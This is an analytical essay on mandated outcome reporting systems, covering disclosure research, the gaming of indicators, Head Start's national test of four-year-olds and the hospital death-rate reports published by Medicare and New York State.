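# When Mandatory Outcome Reporting Succeeds or Fails, and What It Means for AI Developers

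## What a mandated outcome reporting system is and how it can fail

A mandated outcome reporting system legally requires organisations to report the results of their activity, in a set form, to a named recipient. The recipient may be a regulator, a research body or the public. Under such systems, hospitals report deaths after surgery, factories report the chemicals they release and airlines report accidents. Governments also impose the duty on themselves. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, for example, requires US federal agencies to supply yearly data on the outcomes of each major programme. California also requires companies that train the largest artificial intelligence models to report certain safety incidents to the state.

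These laws are one kind of disclosure rule. The US federal government adopted 133 disclosure rules between 1996 and 2005, according to a review in The American Prospect. The count comes from Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, who ran a research project on transparency at Harvard. Their book *Full Disclosure* (2009) analyses eighteen American and international policies and finds that such policies are frequently ineffective or even counterproductive, although the best improve markets and public debate.

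### Outcomes, procedures and near misses

Many disclosure rules don't require anyone to report outcomes. A food label, for example, lists what is in a soup but not what happened to the people who ate it. *How Federal Programs Use Outcome Information* (Hatry, Morley and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes between inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the money and staff time that go into a programme, and outputs are the work it completes, such as miles of road repaired. Outcomes are events or conditions outside the programme that matter directly to its customers or the public, such as cleaner air. A quick answer to a telephone call is an intermediate outcome, because it doesn't show whether the caller got help.

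Health care has a similar division. Staffing ratios describe a hospital's structure, the share of patients who receive a recommended treatment describes its procedures, and deaths and readmissions are outcomes. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a nurse spots a wrong dose before giving it. People can learn as much about causes from a near miss as from an injury, but because no patient is hurt, outsiders seldom learn of it unless the person who noticed chooses to report it.

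Outcomes are appealing to measure because they are what the activity is for. *The Limits of Using Outcomes as Quality Measures*, an article on psychiatric care, explains why they are hard to use. Many important matters have no usable outcome measure. Some outcomes are too rare. For example, only the largest psychiatric hospitals see enough suicides after a stay to produce a reliable figure. Others appear so long after treatment that nobody can confidently attribute them to it. Relying on outcome measures also assumes that providers know how to do better and lack only the motive, which may be false. The article recommends combining outcome measures with measures of structure and procedure.

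### One report, from event to use

Suppose that a hospital patient bleeds badly after a nurse gives too much of a blood-thinning drug. For the system to work, someone must first detect this event by noticing the bleeding and connecting it with the dose. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) point out in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that mistakes in hospitals usually happen with few people present, and that patients, nurses and even doctors may never know of them. When the LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City began to search its computerised records for warning signs, it detected sixty times as many adverse drug events as before, according to an earlier paper with the same main title (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2002).

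Next, someone must decide whether the case meets the reporting threshold, which is the type or severity of event that must be reported. Telling an error from an unavoidable complication can take a long investigation and expert judgement, and the people deciding may be the nurse's colleagues. If they file a report, the recipient can check it against records that the hospital does not control, such as death certificates or insurance claims. An analyst must then count the case with others, divide the total by the number of patients treated and adjust for how ill they were, because one bleeding patient means little alone.

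The last stage is use, when someone makes a different decision because of the results. The hospital might put bar codes on its drugs, an insurer might send patients elsewhere, or a regulator might inspect the ward. If none of them acts, the earlier stages have had no practical effect.

### Why a count of reports can mislead

The first three stages fit into a simple formula:

reports = events × share detected × share reported

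The last term is the share of detected events that the organisation goes on to report. Two invented firms show what follows.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 100 | 200 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share of those reported | 90% | 50% |
| Reports | 72 | 20 |

Firm B has twice as many events but fewer than a third as many reports. A regulator, journalist or customer who sees only the bottom row will wrongly conclude that Firm B is safer.

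Trends in reports mislead in the same way. If firm B halves its events to 100 and raises detection to 80%, while still reporting half of what it finds, its reports double from 20 to 40. The public record would suggest that the firm had become less safe, when it had halved its events and detected a larger share of them. To estimate the number of events, the recipient needs independent estimates of the share of events the firm detects and the share of detected events it reports, which is the main practical reason for verification.

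The formula leaves out false and duplicate reports and treats all events as equally easy to notice, though a death is much harder to overlook than a bruise. Counts of serious events are therefore less affected by poor detection, but these events are often too rare for comparing organisations.

### Three uses, and what sanctions do to candour

Recipients can use results in roughly three ways. Outsiders can use them to choose between organisations, authorities can use them to reward or punish, and the organisations that report can learn from them.

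Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are an example of reporting that works through choice. Since 1997, restaurants there have had to display an A, B or C from a hygiene inspection in the window. In early research that Fung and colleagues rely on, Jin and Leslie found that revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and fell by 1% at C-grade ones, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness. However, county inspectors, rather than the restaurants, detect violations and assign the grades, which removes much of the problem in the formula. Diners also see the grade when they are deciding where to eat. Hospital patients often can't choose this way, since many arrive in an emergency or go where their insurer or doctor sends them.

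In mortgage lending, authorities acted on the reported figures. American banks have had to disclose where they lend since 1975, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 gave regulators a reason to look at the data whenever a bank sought permission to merge. In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused a merger on those grounds. Fung and colleagues record that banks' commitments under the 1977 act rose from $8.8 billion in the years to 1991 to more than $1.09 trillion between 1992 and 2000. It is less clear how much of the change in lending the two laws caused. The 2004 paper summarises research by Bostic and Surette, who found that most of the growth in lending to minorities came from lenders outside the Community Reinvestment Act, and who also credited low interest rates and a strong economy.

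Financial incentives can also strengthen the response to reporting, though perhaps only slightly. *Functionality and feedback* (Greenhalgh, Dalkin and Gooding, 2017) reviews a study in which Lindenauer and colleagues compared 207 American hospitals that published quality data and could earn bonuses with 406 that only published the data. After adjusting for other differences, they found that the hospitals eligible for bonuses improved by an extra 2.6% to 4.1%, depending on the illness. Those hospitals had volunteered for the bonus scheme, so some of this small gain may reflect their enthusiasm rather than the bonuses.

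The remaining use of outcome data is to help the reporters themselves learn. Hatry and colleagues describe sixteen federal programmes whose managers used outcome data to correct problems, spread good practice or plan budgets. They looked specifically for such programmes, so their examples show that managers use data this way but not how often. They also observe that work under the 1993 act had focused mainly on accountability, and that managers had received little encouragement to use the data themselves.

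Sanctions can damage learning because the organisation that would be penalised usually holds the evidence. If a regulator fines whichever of the two firms files more reports, firm A, with 72, can get below firm B's 20 by preventing 73 of its 100 events. It can also get there without lying, by preventing nothing and letting its detection rate fall from 80% to 22%, which costs far less.

A penalty for failing to report encourages reporting, provided that someone has a fair chance of discovering the omission. Some laws add a safe harbour, which protects those who report promptly and truthfully from certain penalties. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, proposed requiring hospitals to disclose deaths and serious injuries publicly, while having staff report lesser errors and near misses voluntarily and in confidence.

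### What buy-in consists of

The fate of that proposal also shows what it takes for those reported on to accept a system. Congress passed no such reporting law, after doctors' and hospitals' associations had opposed public disclosure hospital by hospital. According to Fung and colleagues, the associations objected to the measure, because they doubted that any system could adjust adequately for differences between patients; to the recipient, because they expected the public to misunderstand the results; and to the consequences, because they feared lawsuits and embarrassment. Researchers had found no link between disclosure and liability, but hospital managers believed there was one and acted on that belief.

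The remedy depends on which part of buy-in is missing. A better statistical method might persuade a surgeon who distrusts the measure but not a hospital lawyer. Confidentiality might satisfy the lawyer but leave patients with no information on which to base their choices. Self-interest can also lead to acceptance. Food manufacturers came to accept a federal nutrition label partly because they preferred one national rule to differing state rules.

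### Ways of failing

A reporting system fails most visibly when it is repealed or abandoned. Head Start, the American preschool programme for poor families, gave its four-year-olds a national test only from 2003 to 2007. Other systems stay in force for decades and achieve little.

One cause of failure is non-compliance. A 1959 law requires American trade unions to disclose their finances so that members can catch corrupt officers. In 2000 government auditors estimated that a quarter of unions were delinquent in any year, and Fung and colleagues found that inspections were unlikely and penalties modest. Another cause is that few people use the data, which also happened under this law. For most of its history, members who wanted the accounts had to visit a government reading room or write in and pay by the page. In 1997 the Labor Department answered 8,000 requests from all sources, while the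 law covered 13 million members. Most users over the years were academics or business groups.

A threshold can also be so high that nothing meets it. If a law required reports only of deaths, in an industry whose failures mostly cause injury or financial loss, it might collect no reports for years. Someone reading the empty register couldn't tell whether the industry had no accidents, had only accidents below the threshold, or was ignoring the law.

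Gaming means improving the reported figure without improving the outcome it stands for. *The Limits of Using Outcomes as Quality Measures* gives the example of hospitals that had to count patients' falls. Some kept patients in bed, which reduced falls but set back recovery. Providers can also turn away the patients most likely to do badly.

Campbell's law, named after the American social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. Police clearance rates, the share of crimes solved, show both effects. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could delay recording a complaint until they had solved it, which made the rate inaccurate. They could also offer a burglar leniency for confessing to other burglaries, including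 some he had probably not committed, which undermined justice. Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, and the law doesn't specify how fast the corruption sets in. He thought outside watchdogs could limit it. In Texarkana, where contractors earned money for raising pupils' test scores, an outside evaluator discovered that the contractors had been teaching the answers.

Together with the union accounts, this points to a difficulty for designers. Figures are scarcely worth collecting unless they affect decisions, but people have a reason to falsify them when those decisions are important.

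### When disclosure changes behaviour, and when it lasts

The 2004 paper by Fung and colleagues gives the fullest account of how disclosure is supposed to work. In its six-step cycle, a law (1) produces new information (2), users take it in (3) and act on it (4), and the disclosing organisation notices their actions (5) and responds (6). For example, car buyers read a rollover rating and pick another model, and the manufacturer sees sales fall and redesigns the car. The cycle can stop at any step, or it can finish but produce the wrong result, as when dieters used nutrition labels to avoid fat but ate as many calories as before.

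They argue that the cycle works when information becomes "embedded" in the routines of both users and managers. Users must find the information valuable for their own purposes, be able to understand it, and have it when and where they make the decision. Managers must be able to recognise why users have changed their behaviour and have a reason to care. The authors rated eight American policies on these criteria.

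| Policy | Information | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate financial reports | Profits, losses and risks | Highly effective |
| Restaurant grades | Inspectors' findings | Highly effective |
| Mortgage lending reports | Loans by area, race, sex and income | Highly effective |
| Nutrition labels | Nutrients in packaged food | Moderately effective |
| Toxic release reports | Quantities of chemicals released | Moderately effective |
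| Workplace hazard notices | Dangers of chemicals at work | Moderately effective |
| Patient safety reports | Harm during treatment | Ineffective |
| Notice of plant closings | Planned closures and mass layoffs | Ineffective |

On a strict reading, only company results, toxic releases and harm to patients are outcomes, and each falls into a different effectiveness group, so reporting outcomes does not by itself make a system effective or ineffective. The authors rated the systems using their own judgement of other people's studies, and they chose mature systems, so those that failed early are missing. Explaining success by embeddedness is also somewhat circular, because the best evidence that people have embedded information is that they act on it. The more specific conditions of time, place and format avoid this problem because a designer can check them in advance.

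Whether a reporting system lasts is a separate question, which Fung and colleagues studied in 2002. Disclosure burdens a few well-organised firms while its benefits are spread across the public, so one would expect firms to weaken the rules once the scandal that prompted them has faded. The systems that instead grew in use, accuracy or scope tended to have organised groups acting for users, information that people could understand and compare, and some disclosers who gained from openness. Community groups used mortgage reports to bargain with banks, and some banks discovered profitable customers in districts they had neglected. Union financial reporting had almost no groups acting for users and almost no disclosers who benefited. Fung and colleagues advise lawmakers to strengthen users' groups, enforce the duty to report, link the data to other regulation and fit it into market decisions.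 They consider improvement in use, accuracy or scope necessary for success but not sufficient.

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more critical. They argue that mandated disclosure usually fails and that lawmakers should stop using it, because it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to pick the right facts, organisations have to convey them clearly, and ordinary people have to read, understand and apply them to decisions they would often rather not study, amid many other disclosures. Patients' weak response to hospital report cards fits this argument well. The mortgage data fit it less well, because regulators and community groups read them and most borrowers never had to. The objection therefore applies most to systems that depend on lay readers. Expert recipients still need staff and a willingness to act. The Labor Department had the unions' accounts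 in its files for four decades and seldom checked the records behind them.

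## Head Start's national test of four-year-olds, 2003 to 2007

A government can also collect results carefully without first deciding what to do with them, as the US government did with Head Start. Since 1965 this federal programme has offered preschool education and medical, dental and other services to poor children, mostly aged three to five. In 2004 it served over 900,000 children at a cost of $6.8 billion, according to *Head Start* (2005), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Head Start Bureau, part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), paid local organisations called grantees to run the programme. Grantees ran anywhere from one centre to more than a hundred, and could choose their own curricula within federal guidelines.

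In 1998 Congress told the Bureau to set educational standards for grantees, with goals such as teaching children to identify at least ten letters. From 2000 the Bureau required each grantee to assess its children's progress in eight areas, from literacy to social development. But grantees chose their own methods and did not routinely share the results with federal officials, so nobody could compare one grantee with another. In April 2002 President George W. Bush directed HHS to develop a national system that would assess every grantee's children in early literacy, language and numeracy. He wanted it running by autumn 2003, which gave the Bureau 18 months. The Bureau produced the National Reporting System, a standard test with a supporting database.

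### What the test covered

The Bureau hired Westat, a research company, to build the test, and convened 16 outside experts, known as the Technical Work Group, to advise. The Bureau had planned to measure 13 skills but settled for six because of technical problems and a lack of time. Most of the questions came from existing tests, often in shortened form. The vocabulary section used 24 of the 144 items in the Peabody Picture Vocabulary Test. After trying out the questions on about 1,430 children in spring 2003, the Bureau dropped a section on hearing and manipulating the sounds in words. Experts consider this skill important for learning to read, but the section measured it unreliably.

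The first of the four remaining sections checked whether the child understood spoken English, beginning with a game of Simon Says. In the other three, the child pointed to pictures that matched words, named letters and did simple maths, such as counting marbles on a page. Every autumn and spring, a trained staff member gave the test individually to each child who would start kindergarten the following year. It took about 15 minutes. Children from Spanish-speaking homes also took a Spanish version.

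*The Head Start National Reporting System As A Model* (Zill, 2007) reports that staff tested 396,823 children in 1,787 programmes in spring 2006. That was 97.7% of the children whom programmes had registered as eligible, but GAO had pointed out that the Bureau had no independent count of eligible children to check the registers against. Zill worked for Westat, so he was defending his own company's product.

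Each programme received its average autumn and spring scores, the gain between them, and the share of its children at different skill levels. It could compare these with national averages and with the results of programmes serving similar children. The national averages for 2005–06 show the kind of figures programmes saw.

| Section | Items correct, autumn 2005 | Items correct, spring 2006 |
|---|---|---|
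| Understanding English | 79% | 90% |
| Vocabulary | 54% | 69% |
| Letter naming | 27% | 60% |
| Early maths | 49% | 69% |

These gains don't measure how much Head Start contributed, because children this age learn words and numbers even if they don't attend. Zill acknowledges that the best comparison would be with similar children randomly assigned not to attend. A national study had made that comparison, but repeating it for every local programme was impractical.

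### GAO's review of the first year

GAO examined the test at the request of Democratic senators Edward Kennedy and Christopher Dodd. Its staff surveyed a random sample of 472 grantees and their local partner agencies, and 80% replied. They also visited 12 programmes, interviewed all 16 members of the Technical Work Group and hired three independent experts to review the technical documents.

Their central finding was that the Bureau had not decided how it would use the results. Officials spoke of improving programmes, directing training and help to those that needed it, and holding grantees accountable. Yet by February 2005, after three rounds of testing, they had not said what score was adequate, whether they would adjust scores for children's ages and other differences, or whether they would judge grantees by final scores or by gains. Professional standards require test developers to specify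 a test's uses first, because those uses determine how accurate it must be. If a grantee had to raise its scores by 5%, for example, the test would have to detect a change of that size reliably.

The reviewers also questioned whether the results were reliable (a child would score about the same on another day) and valid (they supported the conclusions officials wanted to draw). The Bureau had tried out the questions at only one point in the year, so it had no evidence that the test could measure growth. It argued that the questions came from tests that had worked well in earlier studies, but GAO replied that the children in those studies often differed from Head Start's and that the Bureau had altered some of the tests. Only about a quarter of the staff who answered the survey agreed that the test accurately measured children's progress from autumn to spring.

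The doubts were greater for Spanish speakers, who made up a fifth of Head Start's children. Spanish vocabulary differs between Puerto Rico and Mexico, and some staff did not recognise words used in the test. Only the Spanish version accepted answers in both languages, so a child who knew household words in Spanish and numbers in English could not get credit for both on the English version. Zill later confirmed that Westat had not tried to make the versions exactly equal in difficulty, since that would have meant testing a large group of children equally fluent in both languages. He thought it reasonable to assume they were roughly equal. If he was wrong, a programme with many Spanish speakers could have looked better or worse than its neighbours because of the difference between the versions.

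### Why each use needed different evidence

To judge a programme, officials had to know whether its scores came from its teaching or from the children it enrolled, and final scores were a poor guide to this. Zill found that programmes' autumn rankings accounted for between half and three-quarters of the variation in their spring rankings, so a programme could rank well mainly because its children had arrived knowing more.

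Gains account for where children started, but they are less precise than scores from a single time because an error in either the autumn or the spring score affects the difference. Zill still put the reliability of programmes' gains between the low and high 0.80s, where 1 would be perfect, compared with about 0.90 or more for their average scores at a single time. A bigger problem was that gains were unstable from year to year. Programmes' rankings by gains in the previous one or two years accounted for only a seventh to a quarter of the variation in their current rankings (a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5). Zill found these results encouraging because they show that the differences between programmes were not just chance. But an official who withdrew grants after one bad year might often have punished programmes that would have ranked much higher the next year.

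Officials needed to know which centres were struggling, and why, before they could direct help. A grantee's average could hide a weak classroom among dozens of good ones, and a low vocabulary score did not show whether teachers lacked training, books or time. The Bureau thought it might instead direct training to a whole region, or to a skill in which children were weak nationally. Testing a sample of children would have been enough to find a national weakness, though regional comparisons would have needed a larger sample. GAO recommended that the Bureau study sampling, which would also have reduced the burden on staff.

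To improve their teaching, teachers needed prompt results for their own pupils. The Technical Work Group warned that scores for single classrooms or children were unreliable, so the Bureau reported only averages for whole programmes, which were more reliable but less useful to individual teachers. Some programmes got round this by copying or analysing the children's answer sheets, despite the warning. Programmes received interim results from the spring 2006 tests in July and full results in October (Vogel, Nogales and colleagues, 2008, *Implementation of the Head Start National Reporting System*), after the children had left for kindergarten.

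### The objections and the government's defence

Many early-childhood experts objected to giving four-year-olds a standardised test at all. They argued that young children may be too shy or restless to show what they know, and that a child who is behind one month may catch up the next. They also thought the test was too narrow because it left out social and emotional development, science, the arts and health. Samuel Meisels, a member of the Technical Work Group and one of the test's best-known critics, told The Chicago Reporter that, as far as he knew, the Bureau was not using the results "in any definitive way". The test took 15 to 20 minutes, but Peggy Riehl, who ran Head Start programmes at Boys and Girls Clubs in Chicago, told the same publication that testing 149 children and documenting the results had taken 151 hours, or about an hour per child.

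Critics also expected teachers to concentrate on whatever the test covered. GAO estimated that at least 18% of grantees changed their teaching in this way in the first year, although the Bureau had told them not to. One staff member wondered whether to teach the word "altogether" because it appeared in the instructions. HHS answered that more attention to letters and numbers might be an improvement, and that earlier reforms might have caused the change. GAO accepted that the change could be good or bad, but the Bureau was not monitoring classrooms to find out whether teachers were teaching children more letters or gaming the test by teaching only the words in it.

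Zill had good evidence that young children can take such a test. In autumn 2005, only 0.8% of eligible children went untested because they repeatedly would not cooperate. Few children got everything right or everything wrong, except that about a quarter could name no letters in the autumn. He also reports a study that compared the scores of 671 children with their results at the end of kindergarten. The correlation was 0.56 for reading and 0.66 for general knowledge, so the test did measure something that mattered for later schooling.

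This evidence gives weaker support for judging programmes. Vocabulary at age four can predict how well a child will read without showing whether the child learned the words at preschool or at home. The Bureau promised not to judge grantees on the scores alone, and it left the first year's results out of its monitoring. That was sensible given the doubts, but grantees didn't know how much the scores would count later.

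### How well staff carried out the testing

HHS paid Mathematica, another research company, to send observers to a national sample of programmes over the four years of the test. In spring 2006 Vogel and colleagues visited 35 programmes and scored how staff gave the test, using the 100-point scale on which staff had needed 85 to qualify as testers. The average score was 92, and 83% of the tests they watched scored above 85. The average for the Spanish version was 97.

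Staff scored one counting question wrongly in about a quarter of tests, and they coached children more than in the previous year. Only about a quarter of programmes gave refresher training that followed the guidelines, and staff in programmes that gave none made significantly more errors. For the last round, in spring 2007, Tarullo, Vogel and colleagues (2008) visited 40 programmes, including extra programmes for American Indian and Alaska Native children. They also watched training sessions, because earlier rounds had found programmes spending less time on them. Across all rounds, Mathematica found that testers met or exceeded the certification standards and that children generally reacted well.

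The data collection therefore worked, at least while little depended on the scores, but the observers could not show what would have happened if funding had been at stake. Nearly all the testers worked for the programmes whose results they were recording, and experts had warned GAO that the test could be compromised within a few years if grantees came to see it as high-stakes.

The system lacked buy-in, both to the measure and to its consequences. In the 2006 study, 86% of programmes had concerns about the vocabulary section. Staff most often raised concerns about how national officials would use the results, and many said they still didn't understand the test's purpose. Some programmes had still found uses of their own. They spent more time on the alphabet or early maths, or used the results to confirm what their local assessments showed. More than half planned to make some use of future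 reports.

### How the test ended

In February 2007 an HHS-appointed committee advised keeping the test. According to HHS's *Report on Head Start Assessment System Released* (2007), the committee had met for almost two years and concluded that, without one universal system, nobody could reliably identify the programmes that needed more help. It wanted HHS to keep testing every child, return results to classrooms promptly, and either combine the test with local assessments or let it replace them where the two overlapped. It also asked HHS to decide what gains programmes should achieve.

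GAO had found that last question unresolved two years earlier. It had recommended settling how the data would be used, and it eventually marked that recommendation as implemented. But the evidence it recorded was thin, consisting of the committee's advice, HHS's stated intention to consider that advice, and a separate study by the National Academy of Sciences.

The results did have one national use. A White House assessment of Head Start included the goal of increasing the share of programmes whose children gained, on average, at least 12 months of vocabulary between autumn and spring. The goal applied to Head Start as a whole, so officials could also have tracked it by testing a sample of programmes. In November 2007, Zill listed the uses of the results as local planning, reports to governing boards and education authorities, and federal reports to Congress and the White House budget office.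 He gave no example of a decision to fund or help a grantee because of its scores.

Congress was trying to renew the law authorising Head Start, which had expired in 2003. *Head Start* (Gish, 2007), a briefing for members of Congress, describes bills from the previous Congress that would have made most grantees compete for their funding every five years, with priority for high performers. These bills gave staff who feared that scores would come to affect their grants some reason for that fear, despite what the Bureau told them. By June 2007 both houses had passed bills to suspend the test until the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it. The final act, which President Bush signed in December, discontinued the test.

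Party politics may explain part of this. Bush had ordered the test, and the Democrats had taken control of both houses of Congress in January 2007. But the House passed its bill by 365 votes to 48, so many Republicans supported it too. Since the bill covered all of Head Start, the vote is only weak evidence of what members thought of the test.

### What took its place

The National Academy of Sciences published its guidance on assessing young children in August 2008, but no new national test followed. Programmes continued to assess their own pupils, as they had before 2003. Mathematica recommended that Head Start give programmes more information on how to select, interpret and use such assessments.

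Head Start later linked funding to quality in another way. Under its Designation Renewal System, grantees that fell short on certain conditions had to compete for their next grant, and one condition concerned the ratings that trained observers gave to classrooms. *Working Together to Ensure All Head Start Children Have Access* (Cubbage, 2016) discusses a federal evaluation of the system alongside research on CLASS, the observation tool. Cubbage wrote it for Teachstone, the company that sells CLASS. Observers using CLASS rate how teachers interact with children, which is a procedure rather than an outcome. Grantees learned in advance how the ratings could affect their funding, and nobody had to test four-year-olds, but the system relies on the assumption that children learn more in classrooms that observers rate highly.

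## Hospital death rates: Medicare's list and New York's heart surgery reports

Federal officials never settled who would act on Head Start's scores. Hospital death rates have more obvious users, namely patients, doctors, regulators and hospitals. The federal government and New York State began publishing these rates within five years of each other. From 1986 until 1993, the federal agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, published death rates for hospitals across the country. New York's health department started with heart operations performed in 1989 at only 30 hospitals, and it still publishes death rates. Both governments counted deaths and adjusted for how ill the patients were, so the choice of outcome can't explain why only one system lasted.

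### How Medicare came to publish its list

The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, compiled the first figures to show its reviewers which hospitals to examine first. These reviewers were outside groups, called peer review organisations, that HCFA paid to check the care Medicare patients received. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Quality Medical Data Is Better Than Ever, Hard to Obtain* (1986), HCFA did not intend to disclose the figures but changed its mind after people learned that they existed. Klein, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation, adds that a flurry of freedom-of-information requests forced the release before statisticians had finished adjusting the figures.

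In March 1986 HCFA named hundreds of hospitals whose Medicare patients had died at abnormal rates in 1984. Some of the results were misleading. Barlow Hospital in Los Angeles, which had the highest overall death rate on California's list, mostly admitted terminally ill patients with lung disease. None of Century City Hospital's 41 heart attack patients had died, although HCFA had predicted that 23.3% would. The Los Angeles Times' *Misinterpretation of Hospital Death Rate Data Feared* (1986) explained that Century City accepted only elective heart patients, so the sickest went elsewhere.

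Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, a consumer group, picked out 33 hospitals with abnormally high death rates after coronary bypass surgery, in which surgeons route blood around blocked arteries in the heart. Of these, 24 had performed fewer than 100 such operations on Medicare patients that year. At each of the 24, more than 14% of these patients had died, while HCFA had predicted about 5%. Wolfe planned to write to the trustees of all 33 hospitals and said the hospitals should stop doing the operation. But a hospital with 40 such patients would exceed 14% if six died instead of the predicted two, and among hundreds of hospitals a few will have that many deaths by chance.

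In December 1987, HCFA published a fuller report on nearly 6,000 hospitals. This time it let hospitals check their figures first and printed replies from the roughly 45% that responded. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Issues Data About Hospitals' Death Rates* (1987), William Roper, the head of HCFA, said that doctors and hospitals should be the main users. He expected hospital boards to question doctors whose patients died unusually often, but nothing required them to. Anyone could also buy the seven volumes for $69, although HCFA warned that the figures did not directly measure the quality of care.

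### How HCFA predicted deaths

HCFA used the bills hospitals submitted for payment and took most dates of death from Social Security records, so hospitals did not have to file a special report. They therefore had little chance to hide deaths, even those that happened after a patient went home. HCFA knew much less about how ill patients had been, because a bill lists diagnoses and treatments but may not show, for example, that a stroke patient arrived in a coma.

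For the 1987 report, analysts sorted patients into 17 diagnostic groups. They then calculated each patient's probability of dying within 30 days using logistic regression, a method that estimates the chance of an event from several characteristics. The calculation was based on how patients of similar age, sex, diagnosis and medical history had fared nationally. Analysts added up these probabilities to predict each hospital's deaths, so ten patients with a 20% risk each would add two predicted deaths. HCFA drew a range around each prediction to allow for chance, and a hospital stood out if its actual death rate fell outside that range.

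By 1992 the report filled 55 volumes, and HCFA had adopted a model of how a patient's risk changes over time. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Medicare Hospital Information* (1992) gives the formula:

risk of death at time t after admission = αe^(−γt) + δ

Here α is the extra risk at admission, γ is how fast it fades, and δ is the long-term risk that remains. Analysts estimated all three from patients' characteristics, separately for each of 23 diagnostic groups. HCFA could then report deaths within 30, 90 and 180 days, which is useful because a treatment's early and late effects may differ.

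The number of hospitals that looked unusual depended largely on the width of the range. In the 1987 report, 146 hospitals were above their range and 180 were below it, together about 5.5% of the total. HCFA put the probability that a hospital would be listed by chance at less than 5%, but with 6,000 hospitals, that could still mean nearly 300 were listed by chance. Another accepted method would have put about 660 hospitals above their range. Henry Krakauer, a medical officer who helped prepare the report, defended the stricter method HCFA used. He also said that "political sensitivities" had limited the release, which left out national and state averages that would have made comparison easier.

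### What critics and validation studies found

*An Assessment of HCFA's 1988 Hospital Mortality Analyses* (1988), by the congressional auditors at GAO, criticised HCFA's diagnostic groups as too broad. HCFA had just revised the groups, which moved about 30% of patients to a different one. Even so, death rates for individual diagnoses still ranged from 4.6% to 100% within the severe trauma group and from 0% to 54.5% within the cancer group. If a hospital treated the worst cases in a group, the model predicted too few deaths for it. Parkland, the main trauma centre in Dallas County, had more trauma deaths than predicted, but an administrator told D Magazine that some of those patients were "basically dead" when they arrived.

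The bills also contained errors. In the records for some periods and places, the type and source of admission appeared to be swapped, and HCFA had to switch them back. After the 1991 release, several hospitals wrote to say that they had billed inaccurately and that their predicted death rates should have been higher. They had a motive for saying so, since a higher prediction makes the same number of deaths look better. HCFA could not confirm the claims, so it printed them as footnotes.

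Some corrections would have made little difference. At Mesquite Physicians Hospital near Dallas, HCFA predicted between 36 and 68 deaths among 324 patients and counted 100. The hospital replied that three of the patients had died at other facilities and that a fourth was apparently alive. Removing all four leaves 96 deaths, still far above the predicted range. The hospital had a better argument about how ill its patients were. Eight of its 12 patients with sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, had died, but their average age was 88 and all eight had come from nursing homes.

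The best way to test the list was to have reviewers read medical records and see whether care was worse at hospitals with high death rates. GAO complained in 1988 that HCFA's studies would produce only tentative evidence on this. By 1992 HCFA could report that its studies had generally found a correlation between poor care and death rates well above those predicted. It also found that adding detailed clinical data barely affected the general pattern but changed the assessment of particular hospitals. Such figures suit a reviewer deciding which records to read first, since the records will show whether a figure was misleading, but patients choosing a hospital can't check this way.

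### Who used Medicare's list

Most hospital leaders saw little value in the figures. Berwick and Wald (1990) surveyed a national sample of hospitals about the 1987 release and received 195 replies (78%). Of the respondents, 54% rated the data "poor", the lowest possible rating, for accuracy, 70% for usefulness to their own hospital and 85% for usefulness to consumers. Only 31% had used the data internally. Leaders of hospitals with average and low death rates were as critical as those with high rates, so the criticism wasn't just self-defence. Hospitals with high death rates, which the list was most meant to reach, were more likely to report both using the data and having problems because of its release.

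Patients barely responded to the annual releases. *Death and reputation* (Mennemeyer, Morrisey and Howard, 1997) examined hospital discharges after each one and found that a hospital with twice its predicted death rate lost less than one patient a week in the first year. By contrast, press reports of a single unexpected death were followed by an average fall of 9% in discharges within a year, so patients, or the doctors who referred them, evidently did avoid hospitals after bad news. The paper concluded that HCFA was right to abandon the list because consumers were not using it.

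The list could still embarrass hospitals. In *A Survey of Newspaper Coverage of HCFA Hospital Mortality Data*, Rudd and Glanz studied 68 newspaper articles and found twice as many negative headlines as positive ones, although nearly 95% of hospitals had death rates within their predicted range. Hospitals therefore had reason to resent the list, which brought them bad publicity and gave them little they considered useful.

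### Why Bruce Vladeck ended it

Bruce Vladeck took charge of HCFA in May 1993 and withheld that year's report. "I'd rather give out no data than crummy data," he told the Associated Press, as quoted in American Banker's *Health care chief's stand would be welcome at FDIC*. He thought people read too much into the figures and that the adjustment did not account for some problems inner-city hospitals faced.

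Vladeck knew such hospitals well, but he also had a reason to protect them. He had led the United Hospital Fund, a New York charity. He was also a director of the corporation that ran the city's public hospitals, according to The Gray Sheet, a trade newsletter. *Mortality Differences Between New York City Municipal and Voluntary Hospitals* (Shapiro, Park and colleagues, 1993) compared the city's public hospitals with its private non-profit ones. Before any adjustment, the public hospitals had higher death rates for heart attack, stroke and head injury but lower ones for heart failure and pneumonia.

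Vladeck could stop the report because no statute required it. The American Banker column contrasted this with mortgage lending data, which federal law required the Federal Reserve to publish whatever its flaws. The columnist knew of no member of Congress who had accused Vladeck of a cover-up. Community groups had used the mortgage data to bargain with banks and would have noticed if publication stopped, but few users of the hospital list would have lost anything when it ended.

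### How New York's system differed

New York's health department covered only bypass surgery, and it used reports from hospitals instead of bills. Hospitals had to report each patient's condition before the operation, including about 40 risk factors such as diabetes, kidney failure and earlier heart attacks. A committee of surgeons, heart specialists and other experts advised the department on which factors to collect and how to interpret the results. The department also audited samples of medical records to check how ill patients had been and how many had died.

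In December 1990, New York State published each hospital's death rates for the previous year. It withheld individual surgeons' results, and Newsday, a New York newspaper, sued to obtain them (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996, *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*). Newsday won, and the state began publishing surgeons' results itself in 1992. The lists came to include only surgeons who had performed enough operations. The report on 1994, for example, named those who had performed more than 200 over three years (Cost Management for Cardiac Care, 1997, *NY hospitals offer benchmark for CABG*).

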